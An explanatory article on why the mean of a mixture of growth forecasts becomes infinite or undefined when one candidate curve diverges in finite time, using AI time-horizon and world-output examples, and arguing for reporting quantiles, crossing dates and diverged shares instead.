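# Averaging forecasts when one candidate curve reaches infinity in finite time

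## Curves that reach infinity, and what it means to average forecasts

Forecasters usually predict growth by fitting a curve to past values and extending it into the future. Often several curves fit the past about equally well. The forecaster can then give each curve a probability and average their forecasts, weighted by those probabilities. This usually works, but it fails when one of the curves reaches infinity at a definite future date, because the weighted average is also infinite on that date, even if the forecaster gave that curve a probability of only 1%.

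METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures their time horizon, which is the length of task a system can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. Task length is the time a skilled human would need. *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, by the blogger titotal, fits two curves to eleven such measurements from 2019 to 2025. Each curve has three adjustable parameters, and they fit the data almost equally well. For 2030, one curve gives a time horizon of a few months and the other gives infinity. Even if a forecaster assigns 99% of the probability to the first curve and 1% to the second, the average time horizon for 2030 is still infinite, so the first curve has no effect on it.

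### Exponential, logistic and superexponential growth

A quantity grows exponentially when its doubling time stays fixed. Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, gives the example of a virus whose carriers double in number every week, so that the growth rate stays at 100% a week however many carriers there are. In symbols, the rate of change is proportional to the present size:

dy/dt = k·y, with the solution y = y_0·e^(kt)

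Here y_0 is the value at the start, and the doubling time is ln 2/k, or about 0.69/k.

Real processes of this kind usually run into a limit. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, derives the standard levelling-off curve, the logistic, by subtracting a second term from the exponential law:

dy/dt = k·y − k·y²/K

The constant K is the ceiling on y. When y is 1% of K, the subtracted term removes 1% of the growth, so the curve is almost indistinguishable from an exponential. When y is half of K, the term removes half the growth. When y is close to K, the term removes nearly all the growth, and the curve flattens into the top of an S.

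Superexponential growth is growth whose doubling time keeps shrinking. World output is the usual historical example. Its earliest doublings probably took millennia, but it doubled between 2000 and 2019. Ord's slightly stricter definition requires the growth rate to eventually exceed every fixed level, so that the curve overtakes every exponential. Under either definition, infinitely many curves are superexponential, as titotal remarks, and their forecasts can differ enormously.

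### How infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time

Ord retells a toy model that the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff published in 1985. Computing speed doubles every two years, and at some point AI systems take over the research that produces these doublings. From then on, each doubling also doubles the researchers' speed, which halves the time the next doubling takes. The first takes 2 years, the second 1 year, the third half a year, and so on. Any finite number of doublings takes less than 4 years in total, so computing speed passes every finite level by the end of year 4.

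The general case needs only the sum of a geometric series. Let the first doubling take a time T, and let each later doubling take a fraction d of the one before, with d between 0 and 1. The first n doublings then take

T + T·d + T·d² + … + T·d^(n−1) = T·(1 − d^n)/(1 − d)

As n increases, d^n shrinks towards zero and the total approaches

t_c = T/(1 − d)

A diverging curve reaches infinity at a finite time, called its divergence date, which is counted from the start of the first doubling. For the diverging curve in titotal's comparison, the first doubling takes 0.3855 years and each later one takes 8.38% less time than the one before. The curve therefore reaches infinity after 0.3855 / 0.0838, or about 4.6, years.

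The quantity's starting value does not appear in the formula. titotal points out that if the first doubling time and the rate of shrinkage stay the same, a time horizon that starts at one nanosecond becomes infinite on the same day as one that starts at fifteen minutes.

A more recent case shows how much of the growth comes at the end. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, argue that AI systems which do AI research could speed up the development of their successors. On central estimates, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half if no other bottleneck emerged. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, work through the doubling series behind that argument. The first doubling takes 4.5 months, and each later one takes about 0.76 times as long as the one before. Nine doublings,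 a 512-fold increase, take 17.3 months. The whole infinite series takes 19.0 months, so all the doublings after the ninth happen in the last 1.7 months.

T in the formula must be the time the first doubling actually takes. A forecaster who instead converts the initial growth rate into a doubling time, as if growth were exponential, gets a different answer, because the growth rate rises during the first doubling. Li and colleagues find that the smooth version of the same curve diverges after 16.65 months if the 4.5-month doubling time is defined in this second way.

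To find the value at a time t before the divergence, set t equal to the sum for n doublings. This gives d^n = 1 − t/t_c. Since n doublings multiply the starting value by 2^n, the curve is

y = y_0·(1 − t/t_c)^(−ln 2/ln(1/d))

### The same curve as a growth law

Economists more often begin with a rule for the rate of change. In his technical paper Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, writes the rule as

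dy/dt = s·y^(1+B)

with s and B both positive. It is the law behind a 1960 forecast that put infinite world population on 13 November 2026. Dividing both sides by y shows what B does: the growth rate is s·y^B, so it rises as the quantity itself rises. With B equal to zero the growth rate is constant and the law is the exponential one.

The solution takes two steps. Gathering the terms in y on one side and integrating gives

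y^(−B) = y_0^(−B) − s·B·t

The right-hand side falls in a straight line as time passes, and it reaches zero at t_c = y_0^(−B)/(s·B). A positive power of 1/y can be zero only if y is infinite, so this is the divergence date. Rewriting the solution in terms of the time remaining gives

y = (s·B·(t_c − t))^(−1/B)

So the value is proportional to (t_c − t)^(−1/B). When B is 1, the curve is an ordinary hyperbola, and halving the time left doubles the value. Forecasters call the whole family hyperbolic growth.

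The growth law produces the same shrinking-doubling curve. Each doubling takes 2^(−B) times as long as the one before, so d = 2^(−B). Solomonoff's halving corresponds to B = 1, and a 10% reduction per doubling corresponds to B of about 0.152. For a given first doubling time, the two formulas yield the same date. The starting value affects t_c in the growth law because the law holds s fixed, so a higher starting value means a shorter first doubling.

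### Superexponential growth that stays finite

A quantity's doubling time can keep shrinking without the quantity reaching infinity in finite time. Ord's main counterexample is the law dy/dt = y·ln(y), in which the growth rate rises with the logarithm of the quantity instead of with a power of it. Its solution is a double exponential, y = y_0^(e^t). A quantity that starts at 2 grows to a 45-digit number by time 5, but it stays finite at every later time.

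This curve doesn't reach infinity in finite time because its doubling times shrink roughly like 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, and the sum of those fractions grows without limit. Ord states a general test for any law dy/dt = f(y) with f(y) positive throughout. The times needed for each small gain in y add up to the integral of 1/f(y) from the starting value to infinity. If that integral is finite, the curve diverges, and the integral equals the time until divergence. The integral is finite for y^(1+B) whenever B is above zero, but infinite for y·ln(y).

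A forecaster therefore cannot conclude from acceleration alone that a curve will reach infinity. If some measure grew by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the month after, and the pattern continued, Ord calculates that it would grow as e^(0.05t²), with t in months. That curve is also finite at every date. Both curves in titotal's comparison were superexponential, but only one reached infinity in finite time.

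### Model weights, mixtures, means and medians

A forecaster who cannot choose between candidate curves can give each one a model weight, the probability that it is the right one to use, with the weights summing to one. In the AI 2027 forecast, for example, the two forecasters whose parameters titotal examined each put roughly 40% on an exponential curve and 40% on a superexponential one.

The mixture, or linear pool, combines the forecasts by multiplying each candidate's probability distribution by its weight and adding the results. A simulation can produce the same combined forecast by picking a curve at random according to the weights, drawing a value from that curve's forecast for the date in question, and repeating this many times. If each curve gives a single value for each date, the mixture for a given date is a short list of values, each with a probability.

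The mean of the mixture is the sum of each value multiplied by its probability. A quantile is the value below which a stated share of the probability lies, and the median is the 50% quantile. Roodman simulates 10,000 paths of economic history and plots the median at each date, with bands that mark every fifth percentile around it.

Unlike the mean, which depends on how large the values are, the median depends on their order and probabilities. Making the largest value a thousand times larger therefore does not change the median, provided that value has less than half of the probability. The median of a mixture has to be calculated from the combined distribution. Averaging the medians of the separate curves is a different calculation, and when each curve gives a single number, the result is the mean.

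### A running example

This example uses a quantity that equals 1 in year 0 and three candidate curves for its future. The curves and their weights are invented for illustration, and the results are calculated from them.

- Curve E is exponential and doubles every year, so E = 2^t. Its weight is 69%.
- Curve L is logistic with a ceiling of 100, so L = 100/(1 + 99e^(−0.7t)). Its weight is 30%.
- Curve S diverges. Its first doubling takes one year and each later one takes 10% less time, so S = (1 − t/10)^(−6.58), which is infinite in year 10. Its weight is 1%.

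The three curves start close together. After one year, E and S both equal 2 and L is 1.99. After two years, E is 4, L is 3.9 and S is 4.3, and modest measurement error could hide these differences. The table gives later values.

| | Weight | Year 5 | Year 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curve E | 69% | 32 | 512 |
| Curve L | 30% | about 25 | about 85 |
| Curve S | 1% | about 96 | about 3.8 million |
| Mean of the mixture | | about 31 | about 38,000 |
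| Part of the mean due to curve S | | 3% | 99% |
| Median of the mixture | | 32 | 512 |

In year 5 the mean is a fair summary of the three forecasts. Curve E contributes about 22 to it, curve L about 7.5 and curve S about 1. In year 9 they contribute roughly 353, 25 and 37,900. Curve S's share of the mean jumps from a fifth in year 7 to two-thirds in year 8.

The year-9 mean of 38,000 is far from the value on all three curves. It is about 75 times the value on the curve with 69% of the weight, and about a hundredth of the value on curve S. If the forecaster dropped curve S and scaled the other two weights to sum to 100%, the mean would be about 380.

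In year 9, the lowest 30% of the probability lies at 85, the next 69% at 512, and the top 1% at 3.8 million. The median and the 95% quantile are therefore both 512. Curve S would show up only if a forecaster reported a quantile above 99%.

The mean also depends heavily on the small weight given to S. Raising that weight from 1% to 2%, and taking the difference from E, roughly doubles the year-9 mean to 76,000. Lowering it from 1% to 0.1%, and giving the difference to E, reduces the mean to about 4,200. The median is 512 in each case.

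## Why the average value becomes infinite or undefined

In year 9 of the running example, the mean is still finite, although curve S supplies 99% of it. In year 10, curve S reaches infinity, and so does the mean. The mean can also become infinite or undefined in less obvious ways. Curves that are close to diverging can make it infinite before any of them has diverged. The formula for a diverging curve can give negative or complex numbers after its divergence date. Even an ordinary exponential can have an infinite mean if the forecaster fits it by a standard Bayesian method.

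### Any probability on infinity makes the mean infinite

Suppose that a share p of the forecast probability lies on infinity at some date, and that no value is below zero. For any finite number M, the diverged share alone adds more than p·M to the mean, because infinity is larger than M. Hence

mean > p·M for every finite M

If p is 1%, setting M to 100 trillion shows that the mean is above 1 trillion, and a larger M gives a higher bound. No finite mean can satisfy the inequality for every M. This holds for any p above zero, so even a weight of one in a billion rules out a finite mean.

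In year 10, curve E equals 1,024 and curve L about 92. Together they contribute about 734 to the weighted mean. Curve S is infinite that year, so the mean is infinite even though S has a weight of only 1%.

A smaller weight only delays when curve S dominates the mean. Curve S adds more than 1,000 to the mean from about year 8.3 if its weight is 1%, and from about year 9.6 if its weight is one in a million. With either weight, the mean is infinite in year 10.

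The diverged share can also be positive from the start. In Roodman's model of world output, random shocks speed up or slow down growth at every moment, so different simulated histories diverge at different dates. He derives the share that has diverged by time t:

diverged share = 1 − F(λ)

Here F is the cumulative distribution function of a gamma distribution, a standard distribution for positive quantities. λ is infinite at the start, then finite and shrinking as time passes. Since F(λ) is below 1 for every finite λ, the diverged share is positive immediately after the start. Starting from world output in 2019, Roodman's preferred estimate puts the median divergence date in 2047. His formula implies, though he does not say so, that the model's mean world output is already infinite in 2020, however small the diverged share is by then.

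### Near misses can make the mean infinite on their own

The mean can still be infinite after a forecaster discards every case that has already diverged, because some of the remaining cases are about to diverge and are already enormous.

Take the solution of the growth law, y = (s·B·(t_c − t))^(−1/B), and suppose that the forecaster is unsure of t_c. Let g be the probability density of t_c at the forecast date t. The probability that divergence comes within a short time u after t is then about g·u. The value y exceeds a high threshold Y when little enough time is left:

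0 < t_c − t < Y^(−B)/(s·B)

Multiplying the length of this interval by the density gives

P(y above Y) ≈ g·Y^(−B)/(s·B)

The tail probability is proportional to Y^(−B). Discarding the diverged cases rescales the remaining probabilities so that they sum to one, but does not change the exponent.

For a positive quantity, the mean equals the area under P(y above Y) as Y runs from zero to infinity. The area under Y^(−B) between 1 and M is

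(M^(1−B) − 1)/(1 − B), or ln M when B equals 1

As M increases, this area grows without limit if B is at most 1 and approaches 1/(B − 1) if B is above 1. The cases that have not diverged therefore have an infinite mean whenever g is above zero and B is at most 1.

A low B causes the problem, even though B measures how strongly growth accelerates with size, because the value rises more steeply just before divergence when B is lower. Halving the time left before divergence doubles the value when B is 1, but multiplies it by about 96 for curve S, whose B is about 0.152.

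In the running example, with the divergence date fixed at year 10, the year-8 mean of the mixture is about 595. Now suppose that curve S's first doubling is equally likely to take any time from 0.8 to 1.2 years, which puts its divergence date between year 8 and year 12. In year 8 no version of curve S has diverged, and the slowest has reached only about 1,400. But curve S has a 28% chance of being above a million, a 9% chance of being above a billion and a 3% chance of being above a trillion. Multiplying each threshold by its probability gives lower bounds on curve S's mean of 280,000, then 90 million, then 30 billion. These bounds rise without limit as the threshold increases, so curve S's mean is infinite, and so is the mean of a mixture in which curve S has a weight of 1%.

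The following table applies the rule to three values of B. The mean is finite only if a thousandfold rise in the threshold reduces the tail probability by a factor of more than 1,000.

| | B | Fall in tail probability when Y rises 1,000-fold | Mean without the diverged share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curve S | about 0.152 | 2.9-fold | Infinite |
| World output, Roodman | 0.55 | 45-fold | Infinite |
| World population, 1960 fit | about 1.01 | 1,070-fold | Just finite |

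Roodman's estimate for world output has a standard error of 0.05, so it lies nine standard errors below 1. The tail also follows from his equations, although he does not derive it. He models X = Y^(−B), which reaches zero when output Y reaches infinity. In the best-fitting version of the model, the probability density of X just above zero is finite and positive. Converting that density from X to Y multiplies it by B·Y^(−B−1), and integrating the result above a threshold gives a tail proportional to Y^(−B).

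In the 1960 population forecast by von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, population is proportional to the time left before divergence raised to the power −0.99, so B is 1/0.99, or about 1.01. If the forecaster is unsure of the divergence date, the mean over the cases that have not diverged is finite only because B is slightly above 1. Each thousandfold range of population sizes contributes only about 7% less to that mean than the range below it, so most of the mean comes from populations that could never exist. If any share of the cases has diverged, the mean over all cases is infinite.

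For some series, the estimates do not show whether B is above or below 1. When Roodman fits his model to income per person in France, he estimates B at 0.945, with a standard error of 0.262. The model fits poorly, but even if it fit well, a forecaster could not tell from this estimate whether the mean of the cases that have not diverged is finite.

Forecasters often allow for very early divergence without intending to. The AI 2027 forecast estimates when AI systems will be able to replace human AI researchers at coding. According to titotal, the forecasters draw the first doubling time of its superexponential curve from a lognormal distribution with an 80% interval of 2.5 to 9 months, and each later doubling takes 10% less time. The doubling times add up to ten times the first, so the divergence date has an 80% interval of 25 to 90 months from the start. A lognormal distribution has positive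 density at every positive value, so the mean time horizon on this curve is infinite for every date after the start. By month 25, one draw in ten has diverged. These figures leave out the model's separate adjustment for AI speeding up its own development. The forecasters do not need the mean, because they calculate when the time horizon crosses a threshold.

### The formula gives nonsense after the divergence date

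The formula for curve S is y = (1 − t/10)^(−6.58). After year 10, the number in brackets is negative. Raising a negative number to a power that is not a whole number generally gives a complex number, which includes a multiple of i, the square root of −1. For year 11, the formula gives about −0.93 million − 3.68 million·i.

titotal ran into this when he asked what the AI 2027 curve implied for 2030. The curve starts in 2025 at a time horizon of 15 minutes, with a first doubling of 4.5 months, so it diverges after 45 months. When he entered 2030 into the equation, he obtained "-2542 - 11372i". He does not conclude that the curve is invalid. A forecaster could defend it as an approximation over a short period, he writes, and the AI 2027 model switches to a different forecasting method once the time horizon passes a certain level.

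A forecaster can readily see that a complex number is an error, but other values of B give real numbers, which are easier to miss. Suppose a curve starts at 1 and diverges in year 10. If B is 1, the formula is 1/(1 − t/10), which gives −10 for year 11. If B is 0.5, the formula is 1/(1 − t/10)², which gives 100 for year 11. The 100 looks plausible, but the formula also gives 100 for year 9, and its values fall after year 10, whereas under the growth law y never falls. The growth law determines the curve only up to the divergence date, and the formula's later values have no connection to the starting value.

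If the forecaster keeps the curve's values past the divergence date and that date is uncertain, the mean can become undefined instead of infinite. With B equal to 1, the value at time t is C/(t_c − t) for some positive constant C, which is a huge positive number just before the divergence date t_c and a huge negative number just after it. For large Y, the probabilities of a value above Y and of a value below −Y are both proportional to 1/Y. The positive values therefore contribute plus infinity to the mean and the negative values contribute minus infinity, so their sum is undefined.

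The Cauchy distribution is the textbook example of an undefined mean. Its density, 1/(π(1 + y²)), is symmetric about zero, and the probability of a value beyond Y on either side is roughly proportional to 1/Y when Y is large. The average depends on the limits used to calculate it. Including values between −M and M gives zero for every M, but including those between −M and 2M gives a result that approaches ln 2/π, or about 0.22, as M increases. Simulation does not give a stable estimate either, because the average of a million draws is exactly as spread out as a single draw.

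Curve S has both problems. When its divergence date is uncertain, cases just short of that date contribute plus infinity to the mean, while cases just past it contribute minus infinity to the mean's real part, so the mean is undefined. If a forecaster instead records every value after divergence as plus infinity, the mean is infinite because a positive share of cases has diverged.

### A fitted exponential can have an infinite mean too

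An exponential curve never reaches infinity in finite time, but its forecast can still have an infinite mean if the forecaster estimates both the trend and the size of the noise from the data.

To fit an exponential, a forecaster usually fits a straight line to the logarithm of the quantity:

ln y = a + b·t + noise

Assume that the noise follows a normal distribution with variance v. If the forecaster knows v, the forecast of ln y is also normal, with some centre m and a variance h·v. The factor h is above 1 because the forecast includes uncertainty about the line as well as the noise. The mean of y is then

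mean of y = e^(m + h·v/2)

This is finite. In practice the forecaster does not know v, and has to average this expression over all its possible values. Under the standard priors, the probability density of v given the data falls like a power of v when v is large:

density of v ∝ v^(−k/2 − 1)

Here k is the degrees of freedom, which in the simplest case is the number of observations minus two. The average therefore includes the integral of e^(h·v/2)·v^(−k/2 − 1) up to infinity. The exponential eventually outgrows any power of v, so the integral is infinite. More observations raise k, but the integral remains infinite for any finite number of them.

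Averaging over v turns the normal forecast of ln y into a Student-t distribution, which has heavier tails. Its density falls like a power of ln y, while y grows exponentially with ln y. The mean of y is the integral of their product, so it is again infinite.

Economists know this result from the theory of choice. They often assume constant relative risk aversion (CRRA), under which the utility of consuming an amount z is z^(1−α)/(1−α), where α is positive and not equal to 1. Calculating expected utility then requires the mean of z^(1−α). Geweke (2001), in *A note on some limitations of CRRA utility*, showed that small changes to the distribution or to the prior information can determine whether expected utility exists. Ñíguez, Paya and colleagues (2011), in *On the stability of the CRRA utility under high degrees of uncertainty*, restate Geweke's finding that if ln z follows a Student-t distribution,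 z raised to any nonzero power has no finite mean. The mean of y in a forecast is the case where the power is 1. Weitzman's "dismal theorem" about catastrophic risk relies on the same mechanism.

Ñíguez and colleagues also report that, according to Geweke, expected utility fails for lognormal data whatever prior Bayesian learning starts from. The derivation above supports a narrower claim, because if the prior rules out every variance above some limit, the integral over v stops at that limit and the mean of y is finite. The mean can therefore be infinite only if the prior allows arbitrarily large variances, and ordinary data barely constrain that part of the prior.

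Whether the mean is finite also depends on the assumed shape of the distribution. Ñíguez and colleagues replace the Student-t distribution with a normal density multiplied by a polynomial. This density can still allow more extreme outcomes than the normal, but its tails fall faster than any exponential rises, so the mean is always finite. They note that data often cannot distinguish between the competing distributions. Their proposal makes the calculation possible but is not evidence that the true tail is thin.

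This infinity usually comes from extremely unlikely values, as a rough calculation shows. Eleven observations, the number in titotal's comparison, leave nine degrees of freedom. Suppose the forecast of ln y has a scale of 0.5, which in a normal distribution would be the standard deviation. Above the centre, contributions to the mean at first shrink as y rises, and they start to grow again only when y is about 17,500 times its median. The chance of exceeding that value is roughly one in 180 million, so a simulation with 10,000 draws would almost certainly never reach it and would give a stable, finite average. Curve S is a much bigger problem in practice, since it already dominates the mean in year 8 with a weight of 1%.

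### A mixture inherits its heaviest tail

The probability that a mixture exceeds a threshold is the weighted sum of the probabilities for its components:

P(y above Y) = w_1·P_1(y above Y) + w_2·P_2(y above Y) + …

Suppose that component 1 has the heaviest tail, so that every other component's tail probability becomes negligible beside it as Y increases. Dividing the equation by P_1(y above Y) makes every term after the first shrink towards zero. For large Y, then,

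P(y above Y) ≈ w_1·P_1(y above Y)

Curve S's weight scales the mixture's tail but does not change how fast it falls. In the year-8 example with an uncertain divergence date, curve S has a 9% chance of exceeding a billion, so the mixture has a 0.09% chance. If the forecaster reduces the weight to one in a million, the mixture's chance falls to about one in 11 million, but the tail is still proportional to Y^(−0.152) and the mean is still infinite. Adding well-behaved curves does not make the mean finite either, unless they take all of curve S's weight.

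Roodman's model contains an example of the rule within a single forecast. At any date, the distribution of X for histories that have not diverged is a weighted sum of infinitely many gamma distributions. As X approaches zero, the density of the first one stays positive while the densities of all the others fall to zero, so only the first contributes to the sum's density at zero. Roodman's condition for a gamma distribution to have a finite average of X^(−1/B) implies that, when B is 0.55, the first component gives an infinite mean for output and every other component gives a finite one. The first component is enough to make mean output infinite for the whole sum.

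If the forecaster fits curve E, the ordinary exponential, by Bayesian regression, its tail probability falls like a power of ln Y. This is eventually slower than any power of Y, so curve E has a heavier tail than the near misses of curve S. But with nine degrees of freedom, a scale of 0.5 and the year-8 weights, curve E's tail overtakes curve S's only at values above roughly 10^130, so curve S supplies nearly all of the extreme probability at any threshold a forecaster might care about.

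### What stays finite

A quantile remains finite as long as its level is below one minus the diverged share. In year 10 of the running example, with the divergence date fixed again, 1% of the probability is at infinity. The median and the 95% quantile are both 1,024, and only quantiles above 99% are infinite. The median becomes infinite once the diverged share passes one half.

The probability of exceeding a fixed threshold always exists, because it is always between 0 and 1. In year 9 the probability that the quantity exceeds 1,000 is 1%, all of it from curve S. In year 10 it is 70%, because curve E has also passed 1,000. Shifting one percentage point of weight to a curve from the others changes this probability by at most one percentage point, whereas the same change in curve S's weight roughly doubled the year-9 mean.

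Crossing dates also have well-defined probabilities. There is a 1% chance of following curve S, which reaches 1,000 in about year 6.5, a 69% chance of following curve E, which reaches it just before year 10, and a 30% chance of following curve L, which never reaches it because it stays below its ceiling of 100. The median crossing date is therefore just before year 10. The mean is infinite because "never" counts as an infinite date, so averaging dates instead of values does not guarantee a finite result.

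Roodman treats divergence dates this way, giving histories that never diverge a date of infinity. When he fits the model to data going back to 1 million BCE and starts it from output at that time, 97.8% of histories never diverge, so the median date is infinity. When he starts the same fitted model from 2019 output, the median is 2060.

All of these summaries require the forecaster to record values after divergence as plus infinity. Complex numbers can't be ordered from smallest to largest, so a list containing them has no median. Negative values can be sorted, but they would put the fastest-growing cases at the bottom of the forecast.

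## The case for reporting medians, ranges and dates instead of means

In year 10 of the running example, the mean forecast is infinite and the median is 1,024. A forecaster who publishes the median can keep all three curves at their original weights without inventing a ceiling for curve S or claiming that the curve is certainly wrong. Infinity causes no trouble because a quantile depends only on the order of the possible values, and infinity ranks above every finite number.

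### Reading quantiles when part of the probability is at infinity

Let F(y) be the probability that the quantity is at most y. If the quantity has probability p of being infinite, F(y) is at most 1 − p for every finite y. The quantile at level q is the smallest y for which F(y) is at least q, so it is infinite at every level above 1 − p.

The forecaster finds a mixture's quantiles by sorting the values and adding up their weights from the lowest value. In year 10, the first 30% of the probability is at about 92 (curve L), the next 69% is at 1,024 (curve E), and the last 1% is at infinity (curve S). The 99% quantile falls exactly on the boundary between the finite and infinite values. It is 1,024 here because 99% of the probability is at or below 1,024, but it would be infinite if the finite forecasts had no upper limit, as happens when some cases are just short of diverging.

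The diverged share, p, also limits how much probability a finite central range can cover. A central range that covers a share c of the probability ends at the (1 + c)/2 quantile, which is certain to be finite only if c is below 1 − 2p. A finite central range can therefore cover almost 98% of the probability when the diverged share is 1%, but only about 40% when it is 30%.

When the divergence date is uncertain, the upper quantiles become infinite one after another. Suppose the forecaster raises curve S's weight to 20%, lowers curve E's weight to compensate, and considers every divergence date from year 8 to year 12 equally likely. The diverged share is then 5% in year 9, 10% in year 10 and 20% from year 12. The 95% quantile becomes infinite in year 9 and the 90% quantile in year 10. The median stays finite because the diverged share never reaches half.

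A forecaster can report a finite quantile without deciding how large the quantity would really become in the diverged cases, but has to decide where to rank those cases. Suppose the forecaster ranks them at the top, but the real process would collapse to zero at the divergence date. The diverged cases would then belong at the bottom, and the true median would be the value reported as the 50% − p quantile, where p is the diverged share. The error is trivial if p is 1%, because the true median is then the reported 49% quantile, but if p is 40%, the true median is the reported 10% quantile.

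### From values to crossing dates

A forecaster can predict when a quantity will reach a given size instead of how large it will be in a given year. Curve S reaches every finite threshold before year 10, so its infinite value no longer enters the calculation. The table gives the crossing dates for three thresholds, in years from the start.

| Threshold | Curve S (1%) | Curve E (69%) | Curve L (30%) | Median date | Mean date |
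|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4.5 | 5.6 | 6.6 | 5.6 | 5.9 |
| 1,000 | 6.5 | 9.97 | never | 9.97 | infinite |
| 1 million | 8.8 | 19.9 | never | 19.9 | infinite |

All three curves cross the threshold of 50, and the mean crossing date is 5.9. Curve L never reaches 100, so the mean date for any threshold of 100 or more is infinite, even if curve L has a weight of one in a million. A mixture that contains both a diverging curve and a levelling-off curve can therefore have an infinite mean value and an infinite mean date.

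Quantiles handle "never" the same way they handle an infinite value. For the threshold of 1,000, every quantile above 70% is "never". The central 80% range runs from year 9.97 to "never", so the forecaster should also state the 30% chance of never crossing.

The chance of crossing 1,000 is 1% by year 9.9 and 70% by year 10, because curve E crosses between those dates. A forecaster who publishes the probability for a single deadline can mislead readers, and giving it for several deadlines would show how suddenly it rises.

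If a quantity never falls, it is above a threshold on a given date if and only if it has crossed that threshold by then. These two events are equally probable, so forecasts of values and of crossing dates contain the same information. If the quantity can fall, it may cross the threshold and drop back, so the forecaster has to state which event the probability refers to.

Roodman gives an infinite date to histories that never diverge, and this convention matters most when such histories are common. In his simulation from 1 million BCE, only about one history in 45 diverged, so the median date was "never". Leaving out the others would have produced a finite median that described only the few histories that diverged.

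### From simulation draws to a published forecast

Most forecasters obtain their quantiles by simulation. The following procedure keeps the diverged cases in the results.

1. Draw a curve and its parameters, and calculate its divergence date from the formula before calculating any values.
2. Calculate values only for dates before the divergence date. Record plus infinity for every later date.
3. Check that every date has as many recorded values as the simulation has draws. Stop the program if any entry is missing or is not a real number.
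4. Count the infinite values at each date to get the diverged share.
5. Sort the values at each date and read the quantiles from them.
6. For each threshold, record the first crossing date. Record "never" for a path that cannot cross, and "not by the end of the simulation" for a path that might still do so.
7. Publish the diverged share, the quantiles, the probabilities of crossing several thresholds by several dates, and the results for each curve.

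The first two steps are necessary because a program that moves forward in fixed time steps can pass the divergence date without detecting it. Take the growth law dy/dt = y², which diverges at time 1 if y starts at 1. A program that adds 0.1·y² to y at each time step of 0.1 gives about 6 at time 1 and about 20 at time 1.2. Both values look ordinary, although the true solution is already infinite.

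The third step guards against errors in the software. After year 10, the formula for curve S no longer gives a real number, and many programs record the result as "not a number". The Python library pandas leaves such entries out of means and quantiles by default. If a program checks whether the entry is above a threshold of 1,000, the comparison is false, so the program counts the fastest-growing draw as below 1,000. Numbers above about 1.8 × 10^308 do no harm here, because double-precision arithmetic records them as infinity.

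Quantile software can also return "not a number" when it interpolates between neighbouring draws that are both infinite, because the calculation subtracts infinity from infinity. A quantile rule that always returns one of the draws avoids this.

The number of draws limits how well a simulation can measure a small diverged share. With 10,000 draws and a weight of 1% on curve S, about 100 draws follow that curve, give or take 10. With a weight of one in a million, the chance that no draw follows it is 99%. Simulating each curve separately and combining the results by weight solves the problem.

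For year 10 of the running example, the published results could look like this:

| | Weight | Value in year 10 | Year of reaching 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curve L | 30% | about 92 | never |
| Curve E | 69% | 1,024 | 9.97 |
| Curve S | 1% | infinite | 6.5 |
| Median of the mixture | | 1,024 | 9.97 |
| Central 80% range | | about 92 to 1,024 | 9.97 to never |

The forecaster would also report a diverged share of 1%, a 70% chance of reaching 1,000 by year 10, and a 30% chance of never reaching it.

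### How silent deletion changes the results

Suppose a program drops infinite values without a warning. In year 9, curve S is finite and the mean of the mixture is about 38,000. In year 10, the program drops curve S and rescales the other weights, which gives a mean of about 741. The reported mean falls by 98% in a year, although none of the three curves ever falls. A forecaster who looked only at year 10 would see a plausible number and have no reason to suspect an error.

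Deleting diverged cases distorts quantiles too. If a program deletes the top share p of the distribution, the value it reports as the q quantile is really the q·(1 − p) quantile. If 40% of cases diverge, the reported median is the true 30% quantile, and the reported 90% quantile is the true 54% quantile. The reported quantiles are too low, and the error grows as more cases diverge.

Deleting the cases that never cross a threshold makes the forecast dates too early. In the running example, this removes curve L and raises the chance of reaching 1,000 by year 10 from 70% to 100%. The mean date becomes year 9.92, which is finite only because the calculation leaves out the 30% chance of never reaching 1,000.

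Readers need to know how many simulations a forecaster discarded, even if it was for good reasons. In one exercise, Roodman discarded simulated paths that ended lower than they started, because decay dominated them but not the historical series. He reports generating 1,222 paths and keeping 1,000. Readers can work out from these numbers that, if all the paths started from the same value, the median final value of the 1,000 is the 59th percentile of the full set.

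New observations can also justify deleting a curve, but a computer's inability to represent one of the curve's values is not evidence against it. In year 7, curve E gives 128 and curve S gives about 2,750. If the observed value were 130 and measurement error were small, the forecaster should drop curve S and rescale the remaining weights.

### Scoring a forecast that includes infinity

A score measures how well a forecast matched what happened, and it is proper if forecasters expect to do best by reporting their honest probabilities. Some proper scores are still usable when a forecast gives some probability to an infinite value, while others become infinite whatever the outcome.

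The Brier score for a yes-or-no event is (probability − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. It suits threshold forecasts because it always lies between 0 and 1. If a forecaster gives a 70% chance of exceeding 1,000 and the quantity turns out to be 900, the score is 0.49.

The usual quantile score compares a forecast quantile x at level q with the outcome y:

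score = q·(y − x) if y is above x, and (1 − q)·(x − y) otherwise

If the outcome is 900, the 95% quantile of 1,024 scores 0.05 × (1,024 − 900), or 6.2. The 99.5% quantile is infinite, so its score is infinite. The usual quantile score therefore works only for the finite quantiles.

Rescaling the values extends the quantile score to infinite quantiles. Replacing each value y with y/(1,000 + y) preserves the order of the values and turns infinity into 1. The outcome of 900 becomes about 0.474, so the infinite 99.5% quantile scores 0.005 × (1 − 0.474), or about 0.0026. The score is still proper, because transforming the values transforms their quantiles in the same way. Taking logarithms would not work, because the logarithm of infinity is also infinite.

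The continuous ranked probability score, which forecasters often use for whole distributions, adds up the Brier scores for every possible threshold:

score = ∫ (F(y) − H(y))² dy

Here H(y) is 0 for thresholds below the outcome and 1 for thresholds at or above it. If a share p has diverged, F(y) never exceeds 1 − p, so every threshold above the outcome contributes at least p². These thresholds extend to infinity, so the score is infinite for any finite outcome, even if p is only 1%.

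Near misses can also make this score infinite when no case has diverged. The score integrates the square of their tail probability, which is proportional to y^(−B), so it is finite only if B is above one half. Curve S has a B of about 0.152, which makes the score infinite. Roodman's estimate of 0.55 for world output is just high enough for a finite score, but too low for a finite mean. On the transformed scale, the score is always finite, and it is about 0.051 for the year-10 forecast and an outcome of 900.

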